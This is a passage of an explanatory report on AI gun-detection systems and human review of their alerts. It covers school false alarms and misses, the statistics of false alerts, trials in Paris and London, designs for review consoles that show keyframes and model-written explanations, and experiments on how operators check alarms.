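Omnilert's position has shifted. In October 2025, a spokesperson told CBS News that the system had operated as designed and that the company's involvement ended once the alert was marked as resolved (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for a review*). In its statement on the lawsuit, the company apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It also said that everyone who received the alert had been notified of the cancellation, which may be true, but at least one recipient did not read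 the notification in time.

### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes software flagged a clarinet as a suspected gun. The software sends alerts to analysts at the company's own monitoring centre, who must confirm them before the company notifies the school or the police. Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this extra human layer apparently failed.

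The Washington Post reported that month that police had gone looking for a man in camouflage who was pointing a suspected weapon down a hallway, holding it against his shoulder like a rifle. They found a student with a clarinet, dressed as a military character for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told the newspaper that the company did not consider the alert an error and that it was better to send police than not to. The school's principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

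The analysts failed if their job was to identify the object, but their decision is easier to defend if their job was to judge whether the picture justified sending the police. Someone in military clothing appeared to be aiming a rifle inside a school, and the analysts could not check in person.

A rule of sending police when in doubt has a price, however. Let p be the chance that the gun is real, L the harm from failing to report a real gun, and C the harm from reporting a false one. Reporting it does less expected harm than staying silent when

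p × L > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C / (C + L). An analyst who considers a missed gun 99 times as harmful as a needless lockdown should therefore report anything with more than a 1% chance of being real. Followed faithfully, this rule would let through a great many clarinets. Nobody has published the weights that ZeroEyes uses, and the company bears little of the cost of a false alarm, while a missed shooting could ruin it. A school might reasonably choose different weights.

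The time taken for review may also have mattered. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes a process in which the software forwards an image, a person validates it and the alert goes to the police, all supposedly in under five seconds. The reviewers in Baltimore County took up to two minutes. An analyst with a few seconds can recognise an obvious umbrella, but has no time to ring the school and ask whether it is dress-up day.

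A member of staff at Lawton Chiles might have known about the costumes or recognised the boy. That is the best reason to give a local reviewer a say before the police set out. But if the rifle had been real, people could have died because of the delay. At Kenwood, a local reviewer corrected the company's mistake in about two minutes, although we can't tell from one case how often this would happen.

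### Antioch High School and the missing alert

Neither arrangement helps if the software raises no alert. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert system was active but did not detect his pistol before he fired.

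The school district and Omnilert gave slightly different explanations. A spokesperson for the district said that the gunman had not been close enough to a camera for an accurate reading. Omnilert told Undark that he had not brandished the gun within view of the cameras that were running gun detection, and said that it had since advised schools to enable detection on all eligible cameras. Omnilert's explanation also raises the question of which cameras the software was analysing, which an organisation can check in advance.

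In May 2026, a student injured in the shooting sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system (NewsChannel 5, *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*). He alleges that Omnilert overstated what its product could do and later removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website.

This was an omission for the reviewers, because they had no alert to confirm or cancel. Some systems make it impossible for a person to catch such misses. ZeroEyes told Undark that its analysts see no live video and that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. This protects students' privacy, but the analysts can't notice anything the software has missed.

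Even a perfect alert might have come too late at Antioch. The gunman fired ten shots in 17 seconds. If the software had detected the pistol only as he raised it, the shooting would have ended before a reviewer who needed a minute or two had finished. Quick confirmation could still have helped bring an ambulance sooner, but preventing the attack would have required an earlier view of the gun or a search at the door.

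### What "fewer than 1%" means

Individual cases show how a review can go wrong, but not how often. The most quoted number from Baltimore County is the inspector general's finding that fewer than 1% of Omnilert alerts required staff to notify the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this as 99% of alerts being false. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports it in much the same way.

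Most of the alerts probably were false, but that does not follow from the figure. The share of alerts that staff pass to the police is a record of what the reviewers decided. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on what was really in front of the camera. Imagine 1,000 alerts, of which reviewers pass on ten. Any of the following could be true:

| Alerts for real guns | Real guns passed on | False alerts passed on | Real guns cancelled | Positive predictive value |
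|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2% |

The police receive ten reports in each case. In the first, every report is a false alarm, and in the third, the reviewers have dismissed ten real guns. Only someone who rechecks the footage or learns what the officers found can tell the cases apart.

Some correct alerts also need no response. Software may correctly detect a pistol carried by a school resource officer, but nobody should call the police about it. Counts of detected guns can include replicas. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", but the total doesn't show how many were real.

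The district's figure may reflect human screening as well as the software's accuracy. If Omnilert's team screens every alert before forwarding it, as it did at Kenwood, the district sees only alerts that have already passed one human check. The software's own share of correct detections could therefore be even lower.

The figure is still useful for estimating how much the reviewers filter out. If nearly all the alerts were false, the reviewers must have passed on no more than about 1% of the false ones, which is stricter than the 2% confirmed by the operator at the invented station. The students' lawyer says there are 12 false alerts a day across the county. If reviewers passed on 1% of those, they would call the police about a false alert about once every eight days and spare them nearly 100 others in between.

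The number of alerts per camera is harder to establish because the school system's update gives "over 7,000" cameras, while the inspector general gives 9,500. The system may have grown, or the two may have counted differently. The county's reviewers have 12 false alerts to deal with every day, but a single camera would produce one only about every 19 months on the lower count, or every 26 months on the higher one.

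### Trials in Paris and London

France produced one of the few official evaluations of this kind of software in use. A law passed before the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games allowed police and transport operators to test software designed to detect eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, intrusions and dangerous crowding. The law banned facial recognition in these systems and allowed them only to flag events, leaving any decision to a person.

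An evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior French administrative judge, reported in January 2025 that the software's performance varied widely with the operator, the type of event and the position of the cameras. The software was comparatively good at detecting people entering forbidden areas but had much more difficulty with abandoned objects. At the SNCF, the national railway, it raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects. About 62% were false positives, and staff considered only 21 alerts relevant.

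The software's measured accuracy depends on which alerts count as correct. About 103 of the 270 alerts were not false positives, which gives a positive predictive value of 38%. If only the relevant alerts count, it falls to 8%. The 80 or so alerts that were neither false positives nor relevant were presumably for objects that the software had recognised properly but that gave staff no reason to act, such as a suitcase whose owner was standing nearby. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 38% figure even though only 8% of alerts were relevant to control room staff. Neither figure accounts for abandoned bags that the software missed.

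Transport for London ran a longer trial at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. It tested 11 algorithms on live CCTV to detect things like fare evasion, people too close to the tracks, and weapons. Matt Burgess described the results in WIRED in February 2024, using documents he obtained under freedom of information law. The system issued more than 44,000 alerts and delivered about 19,000 of them to station staff in real time.

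That is about 120 alerts a day on average from one station, ten times the number that the students' lawyer gives for all of Baltimore County's schools. The comparison is rough, because about 26,000 of the Willesden Green alerts concerned fare evasion, which is far more common than carrying guns into schools. The software also mistook some children following their parents through the ticket barriers for fare dodgers. To help the system recognise weapons, police officers held a machete and a gun in front of the cameras while the station was closed.

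Transport for London originally planned for staff to respond to the fare-evasion alerts, but on some days there were more than 300. At two minutes each, 300 alerts would have taken ten hours to review. According to the documents, the organisation set the system to acknowledge the alerts automatically because there were so many and because detection was highly accurate. Burgess's article gives no figure for that accuracy.

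An unreviewed alert does little harm if it only adds to a count of fare dodgers. But six months into the trial, Transport for London stopped blurring the faces of people the system suspected of not paying, and kept their images for longer. A mistake could now do more harm, and nobody could tell from a log full of automatic acknowledgements whether anyone had checked for mistakes.

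## How can a console show keyframes and a reasoning trail before anyone acts?

Before confirming or cancelling an alert, an operator needs to know what the software detected, when and where it happened, and whether anything in the footage suggests a mistake. The recorder holds most of this information, but searching it takes time, and an operator with a queue of alerts may skip the search. A console can run this search beforehand and show a clip, a few keyframes and a short written account with the alert.

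### Assembling the evidence

A detector scores frames one at a time, so the software must first work out which frames belong to the same event. *Beyond the Interface* (Mafi, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this by majority vote. It labels each frame normal or abnormal, then examines nine frames at a time. If at least five are abnormal, it counts the middle three as abnormal, which closes short gaps in the detection. Each unbroken run of abnormal frames becomes one event. On a shoplifting test set that contained 40 events, the system reported 41, of which 30 were correct.

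A reported event counted as correct if it and the real event overlapped for more than half of the total time they covered, so software could mark the start of a 20-second event nine seconds late and still be correct. Those nine seconds might show a man taking an umbrella out of its cover. The clip should therefore begin perhaps ten seconds before the detected start, and the operator should be able to rewind further.

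When an alert is ready to send, the end of its clip has not been recorded yet, so waiting for it would delay the alert. It is better to send the alert at once and add later footage as it arrives, without moving the picture the operator is studying.

Some systems raise an alert only after a detection persists for several frames. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, tested this on 49 videos, 24 of which showed fire or smoke. When a detection in any single frame was enough, the software raised a false alarm on 13 of the 25 harmless videos. With extra filters and a persistence rule, it raised a false alarm on only one and missed one of the 24 real cases. A persistence rule works well when a cloud briefly resembles smoke, but it will not prevent a false alarm about an umbrella that resembles a gun for as long as someone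 holds it that way.

Next, the software marks the object or person, usually with a coloured box. The box is hard to ignore, so the operator should get the unmarked picture as well. The picture also has to be clear enough for the operator to judge whether the alert is correct. *Human factors requirements in the design of CCTV systems*, a 2018 working draft, uses the term "critical detail" for the feature that an operator must be able to make out. On a railway platform, it might be the gap between the passengers and the side of the train. For a possible gun, it is the shape of the object and the way the hand grips it. If the camera is too far away to capture that detail, enlarging the frame won't reveal it, and the console should display a warning that the image isn't clear enough to judge the alert.

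The alert should also appear in the same place every time. In Nguyen, Feng and Liu's *Hotspot* (2015), the console copies any video with an alert into a fixed area at the centre of the screen and leaves the full wall of cameras around it undisturbed. Matching colours and numbers connect each copy to its original, so the operator can follow a person from one camera to the next. Fourteen people recruited on a university campus tried it on simulated footage, and the team analysed the results of twelve. These twelve detected more events with Hotspot than with ordinary highlighting, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of four scenarios, which had few real events and a sensitive detector. In that scenario, they detected 86% of events with Hotspot and 68% with highlighting. Hotspot removes a video two seconds after the detection lapses, which suits monitoring, but an alert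 that needs confirmation has to stay on screen until somebody decides.

The written account usually comes from a vision-language model, which produces text about images or video. The text should separate what the camera shows from what the model infers. "A man holds a long dark object in his right hand" is an observation that the operator can check in one frame. If the text says "An armed man threatens passengers", the operator may not notice that no frame shows that the object is a weapon or that the man is threatening anyone. Each claim should link to the frame and time that support it, and the software should delete any claim without a link or label it as a guess. A later section covers whether the text reflects why the software raised the alert.

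The wording should also be no more specific than the detector's categories. Dumitru and Spînu trained their detector on a single category, "weapon", that covers firearms, knives and blunt objects such as baseball bats. Its alerts can support the words "possible weapon" on a card, but not "gun".

Finally, the display should show what remains uncertain. The record of earlier alerts from the same camera, for instance that 2 of the last 300 were for real guns, would be more useful than a raw score of 0.91, which operators tend to read as a probability. The display should also list what the camera did not capture, such as the seconds when a pillar hid the man's hand, and name any other camera that covers the gap.

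### Choosing the keyframes

A ten-second clip at 25 frames per second contains 250 frames, and the operator has time for perhaps four or five, so the software could choose which ones to show.

1. Take candidate frames from the whole clip, including the margins before and after the event, at a rate of about five a second.
2. Score each candidate for relevance, meaning how large and sharp the object is and whether the hands are visible. Keep this apart from the detector's gun score, so that a clear picture of an umbrella ranks as high as a clear picture of a gun.
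3. Take the most relevant frame and discard any others that look almost the same. Then take the most relevant of those left, and repeat.
4. Make sure that the final set includes at least one frame from before the event, one from during it and one from after it. Reserve another place for the frame in which the object is clearly visible and its gun score is lowest.

Showing only the frames with the highest gun scores hides the evidence against the alert, though it is simpler and the obvious choice for an engineer. Suppose an umbrella is in view for 50 frames and the detector has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a gun in each one. If the errors are independent, it will make the mistake in five frames on average, with an 89% chance of at least three. A console that shows the top three frames will usually present three pictures of a gun-like object and leave out about 45 frames that the detector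 did not classify as a gun.

Neighbouring frames in real video are nearly identical, so errors cluster. The three best-scoring frames may all come from the same fifth of a second, when the umbrella happened to point at the camera. An operator who sees three pictures may mistake them for three independent pieces of evidence.

The reserved frame can also mislead an operator into cancelling a correct alert, because a real gun will score low when a sleeve covers half of it. The object must therefore be clearly visible in that frame. Software will sometimes misjudge visibility, so the operator needs the clip as well as the stills.

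### MRVS, designed with police officers

Police officers helped design MRVS, a system that Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) built for reviewing video from several patrol robots at once and describe in *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*. It is one of the more complete displays of this kind. It would also work with fixed cameras, since it needs only timestamped video and, for the map, locations.

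The team began by surveying and interviewing five officers about the events that matter to them and the trouble they have with video. One detective described searching three or four hours of footage to find a 15-second segment. Another had seen recordings stamped 2 a.m. that showed daylight, and linking claims to times is useless if the cameras' clocks are wrong. A captain said that quick detection was not enough: "I need to know why it thinks this is evidence."

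The team then listed 38 types of event, from shootings to doors propped open, and used a remotely driven robot to film 22 student actors performing 156 scripted incidents on a campus. The robot recorded 20 videos, half by day and half by night.

MRVS processes the video in overlapping ten-second clips. Tracking software draws boxes around people and vehicles. The marked video then goes to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model, with the list of events and instructions to act as a surveillance expert. For each event, the model returns the type, a description, a rationale and a confidence level of high, medium or low. The console shows these on a card with one keyframe. Clicking the keyframe moves the video, map and timeline to the start of the event. Officers can filter cards from all the robots by priority, mark them as reviewed, add notes and share them with colleagues. They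 can also search for a person or vehicle by clothing or colour.

Keyframe selection is the weakest part of the design. MRVS picks the frame with the most distinct objects, on the theory that it gives the clearest overview. In a robbery on a busy path, that frame could be one where passers-by block the view of the victim.

Zhou and colleagues compared the system with Gemini 2.0 on its own. Precision is also called the positive predictive value, and recall is also called the hit rate. The F1 score combines them and is high only when both precision and recall are high.

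| Videos | System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Gemini 2.0 | 0.769 | 0.351 | 0.469 |
| Day | MRVS | 0.505 | 0.534 | 0.497 |
| Night | Gemini 2.0 | 0.623 | 0.368 | 0.438 |
| Night | MRVS | 0.440 | 0.792 | 0.540 |
| All | Gemini 2.0 | 0.696 | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| All | MRVS | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.519 |

The paper reports relative F1 gains of 6% by day, 23% at night and 15% overall. The overall gain is 0.066 in absolute terms. MRVS was less precise than Gemini by day and at night, although the paper states in one passage that MRVS had the best precision at night.

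The test used 1,183 video segments, 379 of which showed an event. At the overall rates, Gemini would find about 136 of those events and raise 59 false alerts, while MRVS would find about 251 and raise 280. MRVS would therefore raise about two more false alerts for each extra event it found. Zhou and colleagues chose this balance because they expected officers to check every alert and considered a missed incident worse than extra work.

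That choice looks less attractive on an ordinary camera. Almost a third of the test segments contained an event, a far higher share than on any real street. The figures above imply that MRVS raised a false alert on about 35% of the harmless segments. With a new segment every 25 seconds, a single camera would produce about 1,200 false alerts a day at that false-alert rate. Quiet footage would probably produce fewer than footage of a campus full of actors, but the rate would have to fall enormously before anyone could review every card.

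Nine officers from five police forces then each tried the console for 75 minutes to two hours. They looked for a fight reported on a bridge, sorted real events from false ones in a patrol shift, and searched for people and vehicles from witness descriptions. All of them felt that it greatly reduced their work compared with searching the footage by hand. Six said that the cards let them dismiss many false alarms at a glance. One detective said that even a wrong alert saved time because he could jump straight to the clip. The officers also noticed that the software tended to miss events that were small, brief, badly lit or near the edge of the picture. They insisted that a person should make the final decision.

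These interviews are good evidence about what officers want from a console, but they do not measure officers' decisions. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many events the officers judged correctly, and no comparison group did the same tasks with an ordinary video player. An officer who dismisses false alarms at a glance might dismiss real events just as quickly, particularly if the keyframe shows the wrong moment.

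The confidence levels raise a similar doubt. One detective said he would double-check everything on a low-confidence alert, but could "rely more on the detection" when confidence was high. That is sensible only if high-confidence alerts are right more often. The model produced the levels itself when asked how certain it was. Zhou and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models can judge their own certainty reasonably well, but they report no test of this for MRVS.

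### VESSI, which logs every frame

Whereas MRVS attaches a paragraph of explanation to one picture, *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs yes-or-no answers about many frames of surveillance footage. The system takes one frame per second and asks a vision-language model a question about it, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" It then logs the frame's number and time, the question, the model, the answer and a confidence score. It logs any answer other than yes or no as "Unclear" and does not raise an alert for it.

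The log is a plain but useful reasoning trail. An operator can open the exact frame, read the question and check the answer. A fluent paragraph about ten seconds of video is much harder to check. But a single frame often can't show whether two people are fighting or hugging, and VESSI's models never process the frames before or after it.

Any console needs to label the confidence score carefully. A language model produces text in small pieces, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. VESSI averages the highest probability from each step, so the score measures how probable the model rated the words it produced. Cavasin and colleagues state that the score is not a calibrated probability of being correct, and use it only to rank the frames.

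VESSI then saves for human review only the frames with a "Yes" answer and a confidence score above a threshold. In the experiments, each model's threshold was the tenth-highest score among its "Yes" answers. The reviewer therefore sees the frames that most support the alert. The "No" answers remain in the exported log, but a busy operator is unlikely to search a spreadsheet for them. The console could easily show a strip under each saved frame with the answers from the ten seconds before and after. The operator could then see when a "Yes" was surrounded by "No" answers and therefore doubtful.

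Cavasin and colleagues tested four small models on 950 videos of crimes and accidents. They also checked 5,909 frames by hand, which gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate for each model. Dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate gives the factor by which a model's "Yes" should multiply the odds that the frame shows the activity.

| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | A "Yes" multiplies the odds by |
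|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25.4% | 6.4% | 3.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.7% | 17.8% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78.3% | 55.0% | 1.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 94.7% | 82.0% | 1.2 |

InstructBLIP answered "Yes" for most frames regardless of what they showed, so a "Yes" from it is nearly useless. But the ten frames from a set of crime videos that it labeled with the most confidence could look persuasive when displayed.

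The false alarm rates are for harmless-looking moments in crime videos, which are difficult cases. On 50 ordinary videos, Qwen2.5-VL answered "Yes" for only about 0.07% of frames. At one frame a second, that is still about 60 false answers a day for each camera and question. The model's caution also makes it miss crimes. It flagged at least one frame in 67% of the crime videos overall, but in only 23% of those that showed shootings. Newer and larger models would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer crimes.

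According to the paper's abstract, review time falls by more than 85%. That figure is based on a comparison of Qwen2.5-VL's processing time with the videos' running time. Nobody timed a person reviewing the results, so how much time an operator would save is unknown.

### The order of evidence and verdict

Designers must also decide what the operator sees first. MRVS puts the event type on the card with the keyframe, so the officer reads "robbery" before studying the picture. Showing the event type first is fast and tells the operator what to look for, which helped in the pilot test with the alley footage. The risk is that an operator who has just read "gun" will mistake another object for one.

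An evidence-first display plays the clip and shows the unmarked frames before the label appears. Without the label, the operator might watch the wrong person, so the console needs a neutral pointer such as "man in grey coat, right hand". The pointer reveals part of the verdict, but the operator can still conclude that the hand holds a telephone.

The most demanding arrangement makes operators record an independent judgement before they see the software's. They might choose between "weapon", "something else" and "can't tell", and then the console would reveal the alert type and the written account. But if every alert is about guns, operators know the software's verdict as soon as anything appears on the screen. Hiding the label therefore works only if the queue mixes several kinds of alert, or includes harmless clips that the software did not flag.

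Each step takes time. The next table uses invented durations to show how that time adds up over the 100 or so alerts that the hypothetical station receives per million sightings.

| Order | Time per alert | Time for 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first, with a glance at the keyframe | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Evidence first, with a ten-second clip | 15 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Operator's own judgement, then the verdict | 25 seconds | 42 minutes |

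The extra work looks manageable at this volume. The delay in a real emergency matters more, because the gunman at Antioch High School fired all his shots in 17 seconds. The experiments in the next section address whether the slower orders lead to better decisions.

There is a good case for acting at once when most alerts are right or when every second counts. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, t the length of the check in seconds, and D the harm done by each second of delay in a real emergency. Let s be the share of false alerts that the check stops, and F the harm of responding to a false one. Checking first does less harm when

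(1 − p) × s × F > p × t × D

At the invented station, p, the share of alerts that are real, is about 0.9%. If a 15-second check stops 98% of false alerts, checking first is better unless one second of delay does more harm than about seven needless responses. If half of the alerts were real, responding first would be better once a second of delay did more harm than a fifteenth of a needless response, and a sensible organisation might well respond first and check on the way. The formula leaves out alerts about real guns that an operator cancels by mistake, which strengthen the case for acting at once.

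F also depends on the type of response. A console could immediately start steps that are easy to reverse, such as bringing up the neighbouring cameras and telling the dispatcher that a check is under way, but wait for the operator to confirm the alert before sending armed officers. People can still act on a preliminary message after it has been cancelled, as happened at Kenwood, so everyone who receives one must also receive the outcome.

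### More choices than yes and no

Mafi and colleagues' system sends users a five-to-ten-second clip and asks them to validate or reject the detection. This two-way choice is quick and produces tidy data for retraining the software, but it forces users who can't tell whether the detection is correct to guess. VESSI shows the same problem in the software itself. With one wording of the question, LLaVA-1.5 returned "uncertain" for 80% of the hand-checked frames, and the system treated all of these as a reason not to raise an alert.

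A console could offer at least four choices: confirm, cancel, ask for another view, or send someone to look. Another view can make confirmed alerts much more reliable. At the invented station, about 31% of the alerts that the operator confirms are real. Suppose that checking a second camera then rules out 90% of the remaining false alerts but also, wrongly, 10% of the real ones. The share that are real rises to about 80%, but the chance of confirming a real gun falls from 90% to 81%, and the organisation has to decide whether to accept that. The calculation assumes that errors in the two views are independent, which is more plausible for a camera at a different angle than for a second look at the same picture.

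Sending someone to look is suitable for an abandoned suitcase. For a possible gun, it is a poor choice if that person is an unarmed guard, who may walk into a shooting. Operators could instead send an officer and explain that the weapon is unconfirmed, which is very different from reporting an armed person.

Any option that postpones the decision needs a time limit. Otherwise operators can use "ask for another view" to clear the screen, and the alert stays unresolved until somebody remembers it. When the limit runs out, the alert should go to a named second person.

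The US security industry grades alarms for a related purpose, to help police decide which calls to answer first. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* (2024) sorts alarms about unauthorised human activity into five levels. At level 0, the monitoring centre does not call the police. At level 1, it calls but has little or no further information. Level 2 means somebody is present, or very probably present, with unknown intent. Level 3 is a confirmed threat to property, and level 4 is a confirmed threat to life.

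Work on the standard began in 2020, and the American National Standards Institute had accredited it by January 2023, according to the trade magazine SDM's *TMA-AVS-01 Alarm Validation Standard Obtains ANSI Accreditation* (2023). Before the standard, monitoring centres had no common way to describe an intrusion alarm to emergency call centres, as The Monitoring Association's *TMA-AVS-01 Standard for Public Safety* explains. The standard's levels describe what people have established about the incident, not how confident the software is. A numbered level is also harder to garble over the telephone than a description.

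The scale was written for intruders, so it does not fit well when a pupil standing outside his own school may have a gun. Level 4 requires a confirmed threat, and level 2 would leave out the gun. A control room that uses weapon detection therefore needs a separate level for "possible weapon, not confirmed", and has to agree with the police beforehand on how they will respond to it.

### A card for an object that may be a gun

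In this invented example, a detector at a railway station raises an alert at 16:02:11 from camera 14, on platform 2. Its score for an object in a man's hand has stayed above the threshold of 0.8 for two seconds. The card opens in the centre of the operator's screen with the clip playing, and the frames appear beneath it as they become available.

| Frame | Time | Gun score | What it shows | Reason for including it |
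|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16:02:04 | 0.12 | Man in grey coat walks in with a long dark object under his arm | Before the event |
| B | 16:02:10 | 0.91 | He holds it at his hip, with one end towards the camera | Clearest frame during the event |
| C | 16:02:14 | 0.31 | He turns, and the object is side-on, with what may be folds of cloth | Clear frame with the lowest gun score |
| D | 16:02:19 | None | He stands behind a pillar, which hides his right hand | After the event |

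If the console had shown the three highest-scoring frames, all of them would have come from the two seconds around frame B, and the folds of cloth would not have appeared.

For the first few seconds, the only text points to the man in the grey coat and his right hand. Then the written account appears: "Possible weapon, not confirmed. A man carries a long dark object under his arm (A). He holds it at his hip with one end towards the camera (B). Seen from the side, it may have folds of cloth (C)." Clicking a letter opens that frame in the clip. A separate line lists the gaps in the evidence: no frame shows a trigger, and a pillar hides the hand from 16:02:16, though camera 15 covers the other side of the pillar. Another line states that 2 of the last 300 weapon alerts from this camera were for real guns.

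The operator can confirm, cancel, open camera 15 or send an officer to look. A clock counts down the 30 seconds before the alert passes to the supervisor. At 16:02:24, the operator opens camera 15, which shows the man leaning on an umbrella with a curved handle. The operator cancels the alert at 16:02:33 and picks "umbrella" from a list of reasons.

By then other people may have seen the alert, and they need to know how it ended. Mafi and colleagues' system removes a clip from everyone else's queue once one person has labelled it. This saves work, but anyone who had already seen the clip may not learn the outcome. Eight of the nine officers who tried MRVS considered shared status updates critical for working across roles and agencies.

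The card therefore stores its status in one place, and every message about the alert links to that status instead of copying it. While the operator was checking, it read "Possible weapon, being checked. Do not respond yet." It now reads "Cancelled 16:02:33. Umbrella, seen on camera 15." The station manager, the guards and the police dispatcher all see the same words. The status stays in a band across the top of the screen even when someone enlarges the picture, because the principal at Kenwood apparently missed the cancellation while zooming in on a student's hand. When the status changes, anyone with the card open also hears a sound and has to acknowledge the change.

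A screenshot doesn't update, so the console prints the time, the status and a reference number across every image. A dispatcher who receives a screenshot can look up the number before sending anybody. A recipient who thinks the operator is wrong can press a button on the card, which calls the control room and changes the status to "Cancelled, disputed" for everyone.

A worried manager can still telephone the police without mentioning the alert. To connect the call to the alert, the dispatcher's system would have to show recent alerts for the same address, including cancelled ones. The dispatcher could then ask whether the caller had seen the man in person or only in the picture. If the caller saw him in person, the police should treat the call as a new report, because the caller may know something the cameras missed.

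## Do operators decide better when they see the evidence first?

People usually decide better when they can quickly check an alert against something that could prove it wrong. A written explanation is less dependable because it can make wrong advice more convincing. There is less evidence on whether operators should see the pictures before the verdict, and most of it comes from tasks that don't involve cameras.

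### Alarms that people can check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 students played the operators of a chemical plant. About six containers of finished product passed a control station every minute. An alarm system showed a red light for a suspected fault and a green light otherwise, and the student had five seconds to send the container for reworking or let it pass. Meanwhile, the students ordered chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing the result.

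In every group, the alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and raised a false alarm for 40% of good ones. Manzey and colleagues varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, so that the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. All the students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then learned exactly how often the alarms were right. Their pay rose with the points they scored. They gained 2 points for a correct decision about a container, lost 2 for a wrong one, and gained 1.5 for a correct order.

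In the first experiment, 56 students could not check the alarms. The design and number of participants match Wiczorek and Manzey's 2010 experiment, described earlier, so the two papers probably report data from the same people. On average, students answered more alarms when a larger share of the alarms were true.

Few individual students showed the probability matching that these averages suggest. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 (nearly half) ignored more than nine alarms in ten, and three answered almost all of them. The other 16 answered some and ignored some, and they tended to answer more than matching would predict (20% of alarms at a PPV of 10%, and 66% at a PPV of 50%).

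In the second experiment, 80 new students could check an alarm by opening a heat image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was correct. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. Students now checked most alarms at every PPV (the share of alarms that are correct) from 10% to 70%. Of the 32 students in the two groups with the least reliable alarms, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second block of trials.

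The next table compares the students' decisions about alarms with the best score someone could get without ever checking. That score comes from ignoring every alarm when most are false and answering every alarm when most are true.

| Alarms that are true | Best score without checking | Students who could check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

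Access to the evidence helped most when alarms were usually false but true often enough to matter. When 90% of alarms were true, students did slightly worse than if they had answered every alarm without checking the evidence, presumably because they left some true alarms unanswered while working on their orders.

Checking also slowed the students' other work. In the three groups with a PPV of 50% or less, they completed 19% fewer orders than their counterparts in the first experiment, who had finished one about every ten seconds. At that rate, an eight-second check meant losing roughly 1.2 points from orders. At a PPV of 10%, checking an alarm instead of ignoring it gained only 0.4 points on average, since one alarm in ten turned a loss of 2 into a gain of 2, but students still checked. At a PPV of 90%, checking gained the same 0.4 points compared with answering directly, but they mostly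 skipped it. They seem to have feared a miss more than a false alarm, although both carried the same penalty. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", but it is a sensible instinct in a control room where operators watch for guns.

### More effort, or more to do

In the third experiment, 60 students had to look up two readings instead of one, which lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. Students in every group checked a little less often, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of alarms.

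The fourth experiment used the eight-second check again and added a third task, in which another 60 students replaced coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. The extra task had a much bigger effect. Students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than nine in ten. At a PPV of 70%, students mostly answered without checking. Checking remained the most common response only at 30% and 50%.

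Even so, the group with a PPV of 10% had the highest share of correct decisions about alarms in that experiment. If nine alarms in ten are false, a person who ignores them all is right 90% of the time but misses every real event the system caught. A control room that judges operators by overall accuracy could therefore reward those who have stopped checking alarms.

Students also checked fewer green lights when they had an extra task. When 7% of the green lights were wrong, students checked about 40% of all green lights with two tasks, but only about 9% with three. When 2% were wrong, they almost never checked them, even with two tasks.

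These results suggest that a console designer should worry less about a few seconds of extra checking than about the operator's other tasks. Opening the clip automatically saves some effort, but a telephone call can still interrupt the operator, so somebody else may have to answer the telephone while an alert is open.

The highest possible bonus was €8 in the first experiment and €15 in the second, which weakens the comparison because the students who could check may have tried harder for the larger bonus. They also saw the alarm before they fetched the data, so the experiments show the value of having evidence available but don't test whether people should see it before the alarm.

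### Alarms with more than one level

A console can also show how likely an alert is to be right, for instance with a yellow light for a possible event and a red light for a probable one. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three such schemes in the same simulated plant. Each of the 44 students saw 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and could not check the alerts. Every scheme produced 68 alerts, of which about 29 were true.

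| Scheme | Alerts, with the share that were true | Alerts the students answered |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 68 red (43%) | 38 red |
| Red and yellow | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow |
| Red, amber and yellow | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow |

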